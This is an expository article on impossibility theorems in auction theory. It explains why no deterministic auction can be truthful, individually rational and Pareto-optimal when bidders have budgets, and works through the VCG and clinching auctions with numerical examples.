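# Impossibility theorems for truthful, Pareto-optimal auctions of different items to bidders with budgets

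## The auction, the requirements, and what budgets break

An auction turns bids into an allocation of goods and a list of payments. Economists and computer scientists study which auctions give good results when only the bidders know what the goods are worth to them. Starting with the economist William Vickrey in 1961, they have found such auctions for bidders who can spend as much as they want, but many of their results for bidders with budgets are negative.

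The central negative result concerns a seller who offers several different items at once to bidders who each have a private value for each item and a limit on what they can pay. No deterministic auction, meaning one that uses no randomness, can always make honesty each bidder's best choice, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and reach an outcome that nobody could improve without hurting somebody else. Fiat, Leonardi and colleagues (2010) proved this for indivisible items in *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets*, and Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger (2012) proved it for divisible items in *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits*. Both proofs cover every deterministic auction, however long its outcome takes to compute.

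The problem arose from real auctions. In *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) point to Google's and Yahoo's advertising auctions, where a budget is part of the bid, and to auctions of Treasury securities, electricity and radio spectrum. Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013) note in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* that Google's AdWords asked advertisers for a budget before it asked for bids or keywords. Google also ran an auction for television advertising in which advertisers picked shows, times and days, then gave a bid per impression and a total budget. According to Fiat and colleagues, strategic bidders could gain by misstating their values in that auction.

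### The model

Several bidders compete for several items. Each bidder has a monetary value for each item. These values are additive, so a bidder who values one item at 4 and another at 5 values the pair at 9 and half of the second item at 2.5.

Additivity excludes many kinds of values. *Pareto optimal budgeted combinatorial auctions* (Le, 2018) gives the example of a telecoms company that values a spectrum licence in California at $1 million, one in Nevada at $1 million, and the two together at $5 million, because neighbouring states can share infrastructure. But the narrow assumption makes an impossibility theorem stronger. An auction that worked for all kinds of values would also work for additive ones, so a proof that no auction works for additive values also rules out one that works for all kinds.

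Each bidder also has a budget. Write v for the bidder's total value for the items and fractions received, p for the payment and b for the budget. Then

utility = v − p if p ≤ b, and minus infinity if p > b.

This is a hard budget. A bidder prefers winning nothing to exceeding its budget by any amount, however good the bargain. It is doubtful that real firms behave this way. Dobzinski and colleagues call the meaning of a budget to the bidders "somewhat of a mystery", since it often doesn't seem to match the cash a firm could raise. They suspect that budgets reflect a mixture of risk control, office administration and limited rationality. If a marketing director could approve another million, the department's utility from overspending is not minus infinity, and the theorems apply only to the extent that the department acts as if it were.

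The example below, which Dütting and colleagues use in their own proof, has two items, both divisible.

| | Value of item 1 | Value of item 2 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bidder 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Bidder 2 values all the items together at 7, so a budget of 8 never binds. Bidder 1 values each item more than bidder 2 does but has only 5 to spend on items worth 9 to him.

The rule computes who gets what and who pays what from the bidders' reports. An auction with rising prices also fits this description if it gives every bidder a best strategy, because the auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their values and play those strategies for them.

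### What the auction should achieve

An auction is **truthful**, or incentive compatible, if reporting his true type is a best choice for each bidder, whatever the others report. A bidder's type consists of his values and, if only he knows it, his budget. The standard example is Vickrey's sealed-bid auction of a single item, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. A bidder's bid affects whether he wins but not the price he pays if he wins, so he gains nothing by bidding below his value. If winners paid their own bids, a bidder with a value of 10 facing a bid of 8 would do better to bid 9 than 10.

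An auction is **individually rational** if no bidder ends with negative utility and the seller does not pay out money overall. Charging every bidder an entry fee of 1 would violate this, because a losing bidder would end with utility −1.

An outcome is **Pareto optimal** if no other outcome, side payments included, makes someone better off and nobody worse off, where the seller is counted along with the bidders. If the seller were not counted, as Le points out, any cut in payments would be an improvement, so only giveaways could be Pareto optimal. When the seller is counted, a giveaway can still fail the requirement. If the seller gives an item for free to a bidder who values it at 3, and another bidder values it at 5 and has cash, the second could buy it from the first for 4 and both would gain.

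The strong form of **no positive transfers** means that no bidder ever receives money. The weak form requires only that the seller not pay out more in total than it collects, so the seller can pass money from one bidder to another. Paying each loser 1 violates the strong form but satisfies the weak one if the winners' payments cover this. Dütting and colleagues include the weak form in individual rationality, while Fiat and colleagues call it auctioneer rationality.

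The auctioneer sees only the reported values, so an outcome can be Pareto optimal for those values and poor for the real ones. Truthfulness is the requirement that prevents this, because it gives bidders no reason to misreport.

### The auction that works without budgets

If budgets never bind, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends Vickrey's idea to many items, meets every requirement. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays the loss that his presence causes the others, which is the highest total value they could have reached without him minus the total value they get with him.

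In the example, the highest total value is 9, with both items going to bidder 1. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have received both items, which it values at 7. Bidder 1 therefore owes the 7 that bidder 2 loses, and would gain 2.

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a short proof that honest reporting is a bidder's best strategy in the VCG auction. A bidder's utility is his true value for what he gets, plus the others' reported values for what they get, minus a number that depends only on the others' reports. His own report cannot change that number, and when he reports honestly the auctioneer maximises the sum of the other two terms, so no lie can give him a higher utility. Ausubel and Milgrom also prove that, under mild conditions, VCG is the only truthful auction that always reaches the highest total value and in which losers neither pay nor receive anything.

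Now bring the budget back. Bidder 1 has 5 and owes 7.

Keeping the allocation and capping the charge at 5 fixes the budget problem but destroys truthfulness. If bidder 1 has the same budget but values the items at 2.9 and 3.9, honest reports give both items to bidder 2. If bidder 1 instead claims values of 4 and 5, he wins both items, worth 6.8 to him, for the capped charge of 5, and gains 1.8. The charge of 7 kept bidders with lower values from pretending to have higher ones.

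Ausubel and Milgrom show that the VCG auction stops being truthful if the budget limits bids instead of charges, even when the bidder could always afford the VCG charge. In their example, two spectrum licences are for sale. Bidder A values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion, and has a budget of $1.2 billion. Bidder B wants one licence and values it at $800 million. Bidder C also wants one, and values it at either $1.1 billion or nothing. With unlimited bids, A would win both licences if C bid nothing and one if C bid $1.1 billion, and would pay $800 million either way. Now suppose A may bid at most $1.2 billion for any package. If C bids nothing, A wins both licences only by bidding less than $400 million for a single one, because otherwise the auctioneer does better by giving one licence to A and one to B. If C bids $1.1 billion, A wins a licence only by bidding more than $800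 million for a single one. No bid meets both conditions, so A has no report that is best in every case.

A more refined adjustment, the Vickrey with Budgets rule presented in *A near Pareto optimal auction with budget constraints* (2025), is still not fully truthful. Winners pay for each item the value of the highest-value loser, but only up to that loser's budget. Bidders never gain by understating their value or budget, but they sometimes gain by overstating them. When they do, the seller also earns more than from honest reports.

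### Why the highest total value no longer works as the goal

A short argument shows that no truthful auction can come close to the highest total value when bidders have budgets, whatever payments it uses. Dobzinski and Paes Leme describe this as folklore.

Suppose a truthful auction sells one divisible item to n bidders, each with a budget of 1 that the auctioneer knows. Suppose also that it always secures at least a share s of the highest possible total value and never pays the bidders. If one bidder's reported value grows without limit while the others' stay fixed, the others' values become negligible, so that bidder must eventually receive at least about s of the item. Now suppose all n bidders value the whole item at 1,000. Any of them could report an astronomical value, receive about s of the item, and pay at most 1, his whole budget. Reporting honestly must be at least as good for him,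 so his honest fraction must be at least about s − 1/1,000. The n fractions cannot add up to more than 1, and the 1/1,000 term shrinks toward zero if we replace 1,000 with ever larger values, so s ≤ 1/n. Giving the item free to a random bidder achieves 1/n in expectation.

So the standard has to change, and Pareto optimality is the natural candidate. Without budgets, only outcomes with the highest total value are Pareto optimal, because in any other outcome the bidders who would gain from a better allocation could compensate those who would lose. With budgets, those who would gain may not have enough money to do so, and many outcomes with lower total value can also be Pareto optimal.

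In the running example, if bidder 1 has money left, Pareto optimality requires that he hold everything, because bidder 2 would sell any fraction of item 1 at a rate of 3, or of item 2 at a rate of 4, and bidder 1 would gain by buying. Once bidder 1 has spent all 5, he can't buy more, but he can still trade items. Suppose he holds item 2 and bidder 2 holds item 1. If bidder 1 trades four fifths of item 2 for all of item 1, he gives up 4 and receives 4, while bidder 2 gives up 3 and receives 3.2, so bidder 2 gains and bidder 1 loses nothing. Bidder 1 values item 1 more highly relative to item 2 than bidder 2 does (a ratio of 4/5 against 3/4), so after spending his budget he must hold all of item 1 before he holds any of item 2. He also needs at least a fifth of item 2 for his items to be worth the 5 he paid.

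Every row in this table is Pareto optimal:

| Bidder 1 receives | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays for the rest | Utility of bidder 1 | Utility of bidder 2 | Seller's revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Both items | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Item 1, half of item 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Item 1, a fifth of item 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

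Bidder 1 likes the top row best, and the seller likes the bottom row best. Pareto optimality depends on payments as well as allocations. If bidder 1 paid 4 instead of 5 in the third row, the outcome would no longer be Pareto optimal, because he could buy another quarter of item 2 with the remaining 1. Many rules satisfy Pareto optimality on its own, but requiring truthfulness as well is difficult because the two requirements together force one particular split of item 2.

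### The no-trade test for identical units

Checking an outcome against every alternative is laborious. For identical units, where each bidder has a single value per unit, Dobzinski and colleagues found that it is enough to check whether a profitable resale exists.

With one divisible good, an outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when the seller has sold all of it and, whenever a bidder holds some, every bidder with a higher value has spent his entire budget. It is easy to show that both conditions are necessary. If some of the good remains, the seller can give it away and make a bidder better off. If a bidder with value 6 holds a tenth of the good while a bidder with value 10 has 1 left in his budget, the second can buy that tenth for 0.6. The first bidder is then as well off as before, and the second gains 0.4.

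The converse takes more work. Suppose the outcome passes the test, and let w be the lowest value among the bidders who hold any of the good. Take any alternative that makes no bidder worse off. In it, no bidder's payment can rise by more than w times the extra quantity he receives (or fall by less than w times the quantity he loses):

- A bidder with a value above w has no money left, so his payment cannot rise. If he gives up some of the good, he needs more than w per unit in compensation.
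- A bidder with a value of exactly w will pay w per extra unit and no more.
- A bidder with a value below w holds nothing, so he can only gain quantity, and he will pay less than w per unit for it.

Now sum these bounds over all bidders. The bidders already held the whole good, so their extra quantities sum to at most zero and the seller's revenue cannot rise. If revenue does not fall either, every bound must hold with equality, which leaves every bidder's utility unchanged. Nobody gains, so the alternative is not a Pareto improvement.

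When units can only be sold whole, a buyer must be able to pay for a complete unit, so the test requires that every bidder who values a unit more than its holder does has less money left than the holder's value for it. If the holder values the unit at 6, a rival who values it at 10 but has only 5 left cannot buy it, so the outcome passes the test even though the rival has unspent money. Fiat and colleagues note that the 2008 conference paper on this auction stated the condition incorrectly and that the error was later corrected.

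When the items differ, the test must also cover barter, such as the earlier swap of four fifths of item 2 for item 1.

### Money that flows to the bidders

The auction must not pay out more money than it collects, but the alternative outcomes used to test whether its result is Pareto optimal may include payments to bidders. There is a good reason for each rule, even though they seem inconsistent.

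Le notes that if the seller gave each bidder a large enough transfer, budgets would no longer bind and VCG would work as usual. In the running example, a grant of 2 raises bidder 1's budget from 5 to 7. The grant must be unconditional, which is why it keeps bidders honest. The bidder with values of 2.9 and 3.9, who could gain 1.8 by lying under the capped charge, now keeps 2 by bidding truthfully and losing. But if bidder 1 valued both items at zero, VCG would give both to bidder 2 for free and the seller would lose 2. Even the weak form of no positive transfers forbids that. Dobzinski and colleagues mention another option, a VCG auction that pays each loser the total value of the others. In the running example, bidder 1 would then get both items for free and bidder 2 would receive 9 from the seller.

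If the comparison outcomes obeyed the same restriction, on the other hand, the rule "bidder 1 always gets everything for free" would count as Pareto optimal. Helping anyone else would mean taking something from bidder 1, who could not receive money to make up for the loss. The rule is also truthful, since reports change nothing, so the impossibility would no longer hold. Fiat and colleagues also point out that bidders could trade among themselves after such an auction and become better off, so calling its outcome efficient would be odd. They want an auction that pays nobody and whose outcome bidders could not improve on by trading afterwards.

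### Divisible or whole items, public or private budgets

Whether items can be split changes which outcomes are Pareto optimal. Suppose bidder 1 gets item 1 for 3 and bidder 2 gets item 2 for nothing. If the items are indivisible, this is Pareto optimal even though bidder 1 has 2 left. Buying item 2 would cost him at least 4, and swapping items would gain him 1, all of which he would have to pay bidder 2 as compensation. If the items are divisible, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, because bidder 1 can spend his remaining 2 on half of item 2, which is worth 2.5 to him.

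Budgets may be public, so that the auctioneer knows them and bidders can misreport only their values, or private, so that bidders can misreport both. Under the capped charge with private budgets, for example, bidder 1 could report his true values with a budget of 0.1 and get both items for 0.1. An auction that is truthful with private budgets is also truthful with public ones, because public budgets leave bidders fewer ways to lie. An impossibility proof is therefore stronger when it assumes public budgets, and a working auction is a stronger result when it allows private ones. Dobzinski and colleagues do not claim that private budgets are more realistic, and earlier economists often assumed public ones. For identical units, a rising-price auction called the clinching auction meets every requirement when budgets are public, but no deterministic auction does when they are private.

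## Identical items: only one auction qualifies, and private budgets defeat it

To prove that no truthful, Pareto-optimal auction exists when budgets are private, Dobzinski and colleagues started with public budgets. Any auction that works with private budgets must also work with public ones, and for two bidders only one auction works with public budgets. They then found a case in which a bidder gains by misreporting his budget in that auction.

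The items in this proof are identical units of one good, like Treasury bills from the same issue. Each bidder values every unit equally, so three units are worth three times as much to him as one.

### The clinching auction with budgets

The one auction is an adaptation of a rising-price auction that the economist Lawrence Ausubel published in 2004. The price per unit starts at zero and goes up. At each price, a bidder's demand is the number of units he can still afford:

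demand = remaining budget ÷ price, rounded down, if his value is above the price, and 0 otherwise.

Ausubel's auction sells units while the price rises. As soon as the other bidders together demand fewer units than are left, a bidder "clinches" the difference at the current price, because nobody else is competing for those units. He may clinch more units later, at higher prices. If the auction instead waited until total demand had fallen to the number of units and sold everything at that price, a bidder could gain by asking for fewer units than he wants, since the price would stop rising sooner.

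When nobody has a budget, this procedure ends in the VCG outcome, and a bidder's demand at each price does not depend on what he has already paid. With budgets, each unit a bidder clinches leaves him with less money, so his demand for the remaining units falls.

In their slides, Dobzinski and colleagues work through an example with three units and two bidders. Bidder A values each unit at 60 and has a budget of 12. Bidder B values each unit at 36 and has a budget of 14. These values and budgets are the originals multiplied by twelve to give whole numbers.

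| Price reaches | A's demand just above it | B's demand just above it | Units left | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | B clinches one unit for 4 and has 10 left |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | A clinches one unit for 5 and has 7 left |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B clinches one unit for 7 and has 3 left |

Neither bidder clinches a unit while the price is below 4, because each can afford all three. Above 4, A can afford only two, so B clinches the third. B then has 10 left, which buys two units at a price of 5 but only one at any higher price, so A clinches one of the two remaining units at 5.

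B ends up with two units and A with one, although A values them more. The total value is 132, and it would be 180 if A had all three units. But A has only 7 left to spend, and B wouldn't sell a unit for less than 36.

Demand can drop by several units at once, for example when the price reaches a bidder's value, which may leave more units than buyers want. The auctioneer sells the leftover units at the current price to bidders whose value equals that price. These bidders are indifferent between buying and not buying, so the auction always sells every unit.

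### Why it works when budgets are public

If the auctioneer knows the budgets, a bidder can lie only about his value, which affects the auction only by setting the price at which he quits. Up to that price, the auction runs the same way whatever value he reported. If he quits before the price reaches his true value, he may miss units that would have cost him less than they are worth to him. If he stays in after the price passes his true value, any extra units cost him more than they are worth to him. So he does best to quit exactly at his true value.

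The no-trade test has two parts. The first, that all units are sold, holds by construction. For the second, take any bidder who won something, and let p be the price of the last unit he clinched. Right after that purchase, the number of units left equaled the other bidders' total demand at p. He bought nothing more, demand never rises, and the auction sold everything, so each of the others went on to buy exactly the number he demanded at p. Those units cost at least p each, so none of the others who was still bidding can have more than p left. The winner was still bidding too, so his value is above p, and nobody who values the unit more than he does can afford to buy it from him. Dobzinski and colleagues check the units sold at the last price separately and reach the same conclusion.

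### Why no other auction works

Dobzinski and colleagues prove that, for two bidders with public budgets and different values, any deterministic auction must produce the same allocation and payments as the clinching auction if it is truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal, and doesn't pay out money overall.

Economists already knew that in a truthful auction the allocation rule largely determines the payments. The uniqueness of the allocation rule itself is the new result.

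The theorem requires the budgets to be what Dobzinski and colleagues call generic, meaning that they never lead to a tie in remaining money. With two units, neither bidder's budget can be equal to the other's or 1.5 times it. If the budgets are 1 and 1.5 and both values are high, the richer bidder buys a unit at 0.5, each bidder then has 1 left, and the last unit could go to either of them for 1. An arbitrarily small change to one budget removes the tie, so the condition excludes very little.

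The proof is by induction on the number of units. Bidder 1 has a budget of 1 and bidder 2 has a budget of 1.4. The base case is a single unit.

Suppose bidder 1 values the unit at 1.2 and bidder 2 values it at 3. Bidder 2 must win, because otherwise he could buy the unit from bidder 1 for 1.3 and both would gain. If bidder 1 instead values the unit at 10, Pareto optimality no longer determines the winner, since bidder 2 can't pay anything near 10. But if the auction gave the unit to bidder 1, it could charge him at most 1, his whole budget. A bidder 1 with a value of 1.2 could then claim 10, get the unit for at most 1, and gain at least 0.2. To prevent this lie, the auction has to give bidder 2 the unit here too.

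Most of the proof uses Pareto optimality to determine the outcome for some values, then uses truthfulness to extend that outcome to values where Pareto optimality alone would allow several. For a single unit, the bidder with the larger minimum of value and budget wins and pays the other bidder's minimum. Here bidder 2 wins and pays 1.

With a second unit, if one bidder values a unit at 0.5 or less, the other can afford both units at that value, so the bidder with the higher value must get both and pay the other's value for each. The remaining case is when both values are above 0.5.

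No unit can then cost less than 0.5. Suppose an auction sold bidder 1 a unit for 0.4. If his value were 0.45 and he reported it honestly, he would get nothing, because bidder 2's value is higher. He would do better to misreport his value and get the unit for 0.4.

Next, bidder 2 must get at least one unit. If bidder 1 got both, he would pay at least 1, which is his whole budget. Truthfulness would require the auction to give him both units for 1 even if he valued each at 0.6, because otherwise he could get them by overstating his values. But bidder 2, who has 1.4 and might value a unit at 3, could then buy one from him for 0.7, so the outcome wouldn't be Pareto optimal.

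Finally, if bidder 2 gets exactly one unit, he pays exactly 0.5 for it. Had he reported a value of 0.51, he would still have got one unit, because he always gets at least one and lowering his report never gets him more. Truthfulness requires the same charge for the same allocation, and individual rationality caps that charge at 0.51 if 0.51 is his true value. The same argument applies to any value above 0.5, so the charge cannot exceed 0.5.

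So bidder 2 always buys a unit at 0.5. Removing that unit and his payment leaves a one-unit auction between bidders with budgets of 1 and 0.9, which Dobzinski and colleagues show meets all the same requirements. The one-unit case has only one solution, in which bidder 1 wins and pays 0.9 when values are high. The two-unit case therefore also has only one solution, which the clinching auction produces. The same argument works for m units. The richer bidder buys the first unit at the poorer bidder's budget divided by m, which leaves an auction of m − 1 units.

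### The lie that pays

Let the budgets be private, and let both bidders have very high values. The auction must still produce the clinching outcome for every pair of reported budgets. Suppose bidder 2 honestly reports a budget of 1.4, and bidder 1's true budget is 1. The table shows what bidder 1 pays when he reports different budgets.

| Budget bidder 1 reports | First unit | Second unit | Bidder 1 pays |
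|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | Bidder 2, for 0.50 | Bidder 1, for 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | Bidder 2, for 0.55 | Bidder 1, for 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.3 | Bidder 2, for 0.65 | Bidder 1, for 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2.2 | Bidder 1, for 0.70 | Bidder 1, for 1.40 | 2.10 |

Bidder 1 competes for both units until the price reaches half of his reported budget, at which point bidder 2 clinches one. If bidder 1 reports a higher budget, bidder 2 pays more for that unit and has less money left for the second. Bidder 1 gets the second unit when bidder 2 can no longer afford it, which then happens at a lower price. By reporting 1.1 instead of his true budget of 1, bidder 1 saves 0.05 and never has to pay the extra 0.1.

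This contradicts truthfulness, and since no other auction was possible, no deterministic auction meets the requirements when budgets are private. For m units, Dobzinski and colleagues give bidder 2 a budget slightly below 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Bidder 2 buys the first m − 1 units, bidder 1 gets the last one, and the same exaggeration lowers the price of that last unit.

Proving uniqueness for two bidders is enough to extend the result to any number. If an auction worked for five bidders, it would also work for two, because the auctioneer could add three imaginary bidders with no money and no interest in the good.

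In the last row of the table, bidder 1 claims 2.2, wins both units and owes 2.1, which is more than he has. To lie safely, he needs some idea of bidder 2's budget. A single profitable lie is enough to violate truthfulness, but the proof doesn't show that a bidder who knows little about his rivals would expect to gain from exaggerating.

A bidder can also gain by reporting too small a budget. Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions*, give an example with four units and three bidders who all value a unit at 3 and have budgets of 6, 5 and 4. With honest reports, the first two bidders each clinch a unit at 2 and have enough money left to compete until the price reaches 3. The third bidder gains nothing, since a unit then costs him what it's worth to him. If he reports a budget of 3 instead, the first bidder clinches a unit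 at 5/3 and the second clinches one at 13/6. The second bidder then has 17/6 left and can't afford another unit above that price, so the third bidder clinches a unit for 17/6 and gains 1/6.

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that bidders never gain by understating their budgets if the good is divisible. The auction then only has to deter them from exaggerating their budgets, which it can do by randomizing payments.

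Dobzinski and colleagues conclude that the auctioneer's knowledge of the budgets makes a truthful, Pareto-optimal auction possible. The size of the budgets doesn't cause the impossibility. If everyone knows that the budgets are zero, the auctioneer can hand out the units in any fixed way. That is truthful, and it is Pareto optimal because nobody has money to trade with. If everyone knows that the budgets are unlimited, VCG works. The clinching auction covers known budgets in between.

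### One divisible good

If the good is divisible, the clinching auction sells it continuously as the price rises, and calculus gives formulas for the outcome with two bidders. These formulas surprised Dobzinski and colleagues because they don't look like those of any earlier auction format.

In the simplest case, one bidder has a budget of 1 and the other has unlimited money. At prices up to 1, both can afford the whole good, so neither clinches anything. At a price p above 1, the limited bidder can afford only 1/p of the good, so the unlimited bidder has clinched the other 1 − 1/p. As the price rises from p to p + dp, he clinches another dp/p² of the good and pays dp/p for it. His total payment from price 1 to price p is ln p.

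Suppose the limited bidder values the good at 3 and the unlimited bidder at 2. The unlimited bidder quits when the price reaches 2. By then he has half of the good and has paid ln 2, about 0.69. The limited bidder gets the other half at a price of 2, which uses up his budget of 1. The outcome passes the no-trade test because the only bidder who wants to buy more has no money left.

If the values are the other way round, the limited bidder quits when the price reaches 2, and the unlimited bidder buys the remaining half for 1, paying 1 + ln 2 (about 1.69) for the whole good. If the lower value is 1 or less, the bidder with the higher value gets everything and pays the lower value, as in Vickrey's auction.

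The unlimited bidder, whose value is 2, does best by bidding truthfully. If he quits at a price p, his utility is 2(1 − 1/p) − ln p, which is largest at p = 2, where it is about 0.31. Quitting at 1.5 would give him 0.26. If he stayed in until the limited bidder quit at 3, he would get the whole good but pay 1 + ln 3, about 2.10, and lose 0.10.

When both bidders have a budget of 1 and the lower value t is above 1, they clinch at the same rate until the bidder with the lower value quits:

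- The bidder with the lower value gets 1/2 − 1/(2t²) and pays 1 − 1/t.
- The bidder with the higher value gets 1/2 + 1/(2t²) and pays 1.

For unequal budgets, Dobzinski and colleagues combine the two cases. If the budgets are 1 and 1.4, the richer bidder clinches alone until he has 1 left. This happens at a price of e^0.4, about 1.49, when he has bought a third of the good for 0.4. The two bidders then share the rest like bidders with equal budgets.

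Uniqueness needs a different proof here, because there is no first unit to take away. Dobzinski and colleagues assume that the budgets are equal and that the auction is anonymous, which means that if two bidders swap their reports, they also swap their outcomes. Let q(t) be the quantity that the bidder with the lower value t receives, and p(t) his payment. They first show that the other bidder must spend his whole budget of 1 and get the rest of the good. Truthfulness then ties the payment to the quantity:

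p(t) = t·q(t) − ∫ q(x) dx, with the integral running from 1 to t.

Anonymity gives a second equation. If a bidder's value is almost the same as his rival's, he must be indifferent between being just below and just above it. Otherwise, a tiny lie would move him to the better side. So

t·q(t) − p(t) = t·(1 − q(t)) − 1.

The only solution to the two equations is q(t) = 1/2 − 1/(2t²) and p(t) = 1 − 1/t, as in the clinching auction.

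Private budgets again make a truthful, Pareto-optimal auction impossible. Suppose bidder 1 has a value of 2 and a budget of 1, while bidder 2 has a value of 2.1 and a budget of 1.9. The formulas apply only when the reported budgets are equal, but either bidder can make them equal by lying about their own.

If the auction gives bidder 2 less than the whole good, Pareto optimality requires that he spend all of his 1.9, so he gains less than 0.2. He could claim a budget of 1 instead, get five eighths of the good for 1, and gain about 0.31. If the auction gives bidder 2 the whole good, bidder 1 gets nothing. Bidder 1 could claim a budget of 1.9, get about a twentieth of the good for 0.095, and gain 0.0025. In either case, one bidder gains by misreporting his budget.

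For a divisible good, this argument rules out only anonymous auctions, meaning those that don't treat bidders differently according to who they are. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out this restriction. The theorem for whole units isn't limited to anonymous auctions.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorem assumes that bidders want more than one unit. Bidder 1 gains by lying because his apparent interest in a second unit raises the price that bidder 2 pays. This lie doesn't work if each bidder wants at most one item, and Dobzinski and colleagues cite several truthful, Pareto-optimal auctions for such bidders.

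The theorem also requires the auction to work for all values, including low ones. Dobzinski and colleagues give a simple auction of a divisible good that works with private budgets if the values are high enough. Each bidder pays his whole reported budget and gets a share of the good in proportion to it. If two bidders each have a budget of 1 and report it honestly, both get half. A bidder who claims a budget of 0.5 instead gets a third. If he values the good at 10, he gains 4 from honesty and 2.83 from the lower claim. If he values it at 2, he gains nothing from honesty and 0.17 from the lower claim. He can't claim more than 1, because he would have to pay what he claims. With these budgets, honesty is best if both values are at least 4. The impossibility may therefore matter less than it seems in markets where budgets are small compared with what the goods are worth to the bidders, at least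 when the good is divisible.

In an earlier result from 2005, *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget-constrained Bidders*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved that under standard assumptions no non-trivial truthful auction with private values and budgets sells every unit. "Non-trivial" excludes rules such as always giving everything to the same bidder for free. Selling every unit is only the first half of the no-trade test for Pareto optimality, so in this respect Borgs and colleagues require less of the auction than Dobzinski and colleagues do, but they need other assumptions.

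Borgs and colleagues also designed a truthful auction whose revenue approaches the maximum as each bidder's budget becomes small compared with that maximum. Its outcomes aren't always Pareto optimal, because it may leave some units unsold. But private budgets are a much smaller problem for a seller who cares mainly about revenue.

The clinching auction with public budgets also does fairly well on revenue. Dobzinski and colleagues compare it with a monopolist who knows all values and budgets and sets the best single price per unit. With m units and n bidders, the auction earns at least m/(m + n) × (1 − β) of the monopolist's revenue, where β is the largest share of the good that any one bidder would buy from the monopolist. For 100 units, 10 bidders and a largest share of a fifth, the bound is about 73%. The guarantee is weak when there are few units per bidder. If ten bidders with very high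 values and a budget of 1 each compete for ten units, the monopolist sells each unit for 1. The clinching auction sells them for 0.5, because above that price nobody can afford a second unit and the competition ends.

All of these results assume that a bidder's second unit is worth as much to him as his first. Often it is worth less, as when an advertiser cares less about the second showing of an advertisement than about the first. *Efficient Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods* (2020) notes that the clinching auction with budgets loses its good properties when each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

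Suppose bidder 1 has a public budget of 10 and values a first unit at 5 and a second at only 0.5. Bidder 2 has a public budget of 1.4 and values each unit at 5. If both report honestly, bidder 1 stops competing for a second unit at a price of 0.5. Bidder 2 clinches one unit at that price and has 0.9 left, so bidder 1 gets the other for 0.9. If bidder 1 claims to value a second unit at 0.55, bidder 2 pays 0.55 and bidder 1 pays 0.85, the same payments as in the lie about budgets. Knowing the budgets doesn't help the auctioneer here, because bidder 1 can exaggerate his demand by misreporting a value instead.

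That example rules out only the clinching auction. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* (2011) proves that no other deterministic auction succeeds for two identical items with public budgets and decreasing marginal values. In *A note on the impossibility of multi-unit auctions with budget-constrained bidders*, Yi (2024) strengthens two earlier impossibility results by proving that no auction for bidders with budgets and decreasing marginal values can satisfy truthfulness, Pareto optimality, individual rationality and no positive transfers together.

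## Public budgets are not enough: hidden interest sets and values that are not additive

When budgets are public and the units are identical, the auctioneer only has to learn each bidder's value per unit, and the clinching auction is truthful and Pareto-optimal. In several natural cases where bidders have more private information, no deterministic auction has both properties, even if the auctioneer knows every budget.

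### Hidden interest sets

Fiat and colleagues studied bidders who want only some of the items. For example, a seller of precious metals may want to advertise next to searches for gold, silver and platinum, but not lead. Each bidder has an interest set, which contains the items he values, and he values them all equally. A version of the clinching auction meets every requirement if the interest sets are public, but Fiat and colleagues prove that no auction does if they are private.

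Their proof needs two indivisible items, A and B, and two bidders with public budgets.

| | Value of each item in his set | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Bidder 2 | 11 | 5 |

Bidder 2 wants both items. If bidder 1 says that he wants both too, the items are identical units as far as the auction is concerned, and the uniqueness theorem of Dobzinski and colleagues forces the clinching outcome. Once the price passes 2, bidder 1 can afford only one item, so bidder 2 clinches the other for 2 and has 3 left. Bidder 1 then gets the remaining item for 3. The theorem doesn't determine which item each bidder gets, so suppose that bidder 1 gets A. (If he gets B, swap the names.)

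Now suppose that bidder 1 actually wants only A. If he says so, he must lose. The argument has two steps.

The first step is to show that bidder 2 must get B for free if he wins only B. In a truthful auction, the price he pays for B alone can't depend on his own reported values. If he valued the items at one cent each, he would win only B, because bidder 1 would outbid him for A, and the auction couldn't charge him more than a cent. The same holds for any smaller value, so the price can't be positive. It can't be negative either, because bidder 1 pays next to nothing for A when bidder 2's values are tiny, so the seller would lose money. A similar argument shows that bidder 1 pays nothing, and receives no money, if he wins nothing.

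The second step concerns A. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 4.5, which is more than he can pay. If the auction gave him A, bidder 2 would get B for free and still have his full budget of 5. Bidder 2 could then buy A from bidder 1 for 4.8, and both would gain. Pareto optimality therefore requires that bidder 2 get both items. If bidder 1 values A at 10, bidder 2 can't compensate him for it. But truthfulness still requires the auction to give bidder 2 both items, as in the proof for a single unit. Otherwise, a bidder 1 who values A at 4.5 could claim 10 and get A for at most 4.

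So an honest bidder 1 gets nothing. If he claims to want B as well, he gets A for 3 and gains 7. He reports his value of 10 correctly and lies only about the set. The lie works because it makes bidder 2 pay 2 for one item, which leaves him only 3 to compete for the other. Without the lie, bidder 2 would get B for free and have 5 to spend on A.

Fiat and colleagues add that bidder 1 also gains from the lie on average if the auction tosses a coin to decide which item he gets. He gains 7 or loses 3 with equal probability, for an average gain of 2. This doesn't cover randomised auctions in general, because the uniqueness theorem that fixes the payments applies only to deterministic ones.

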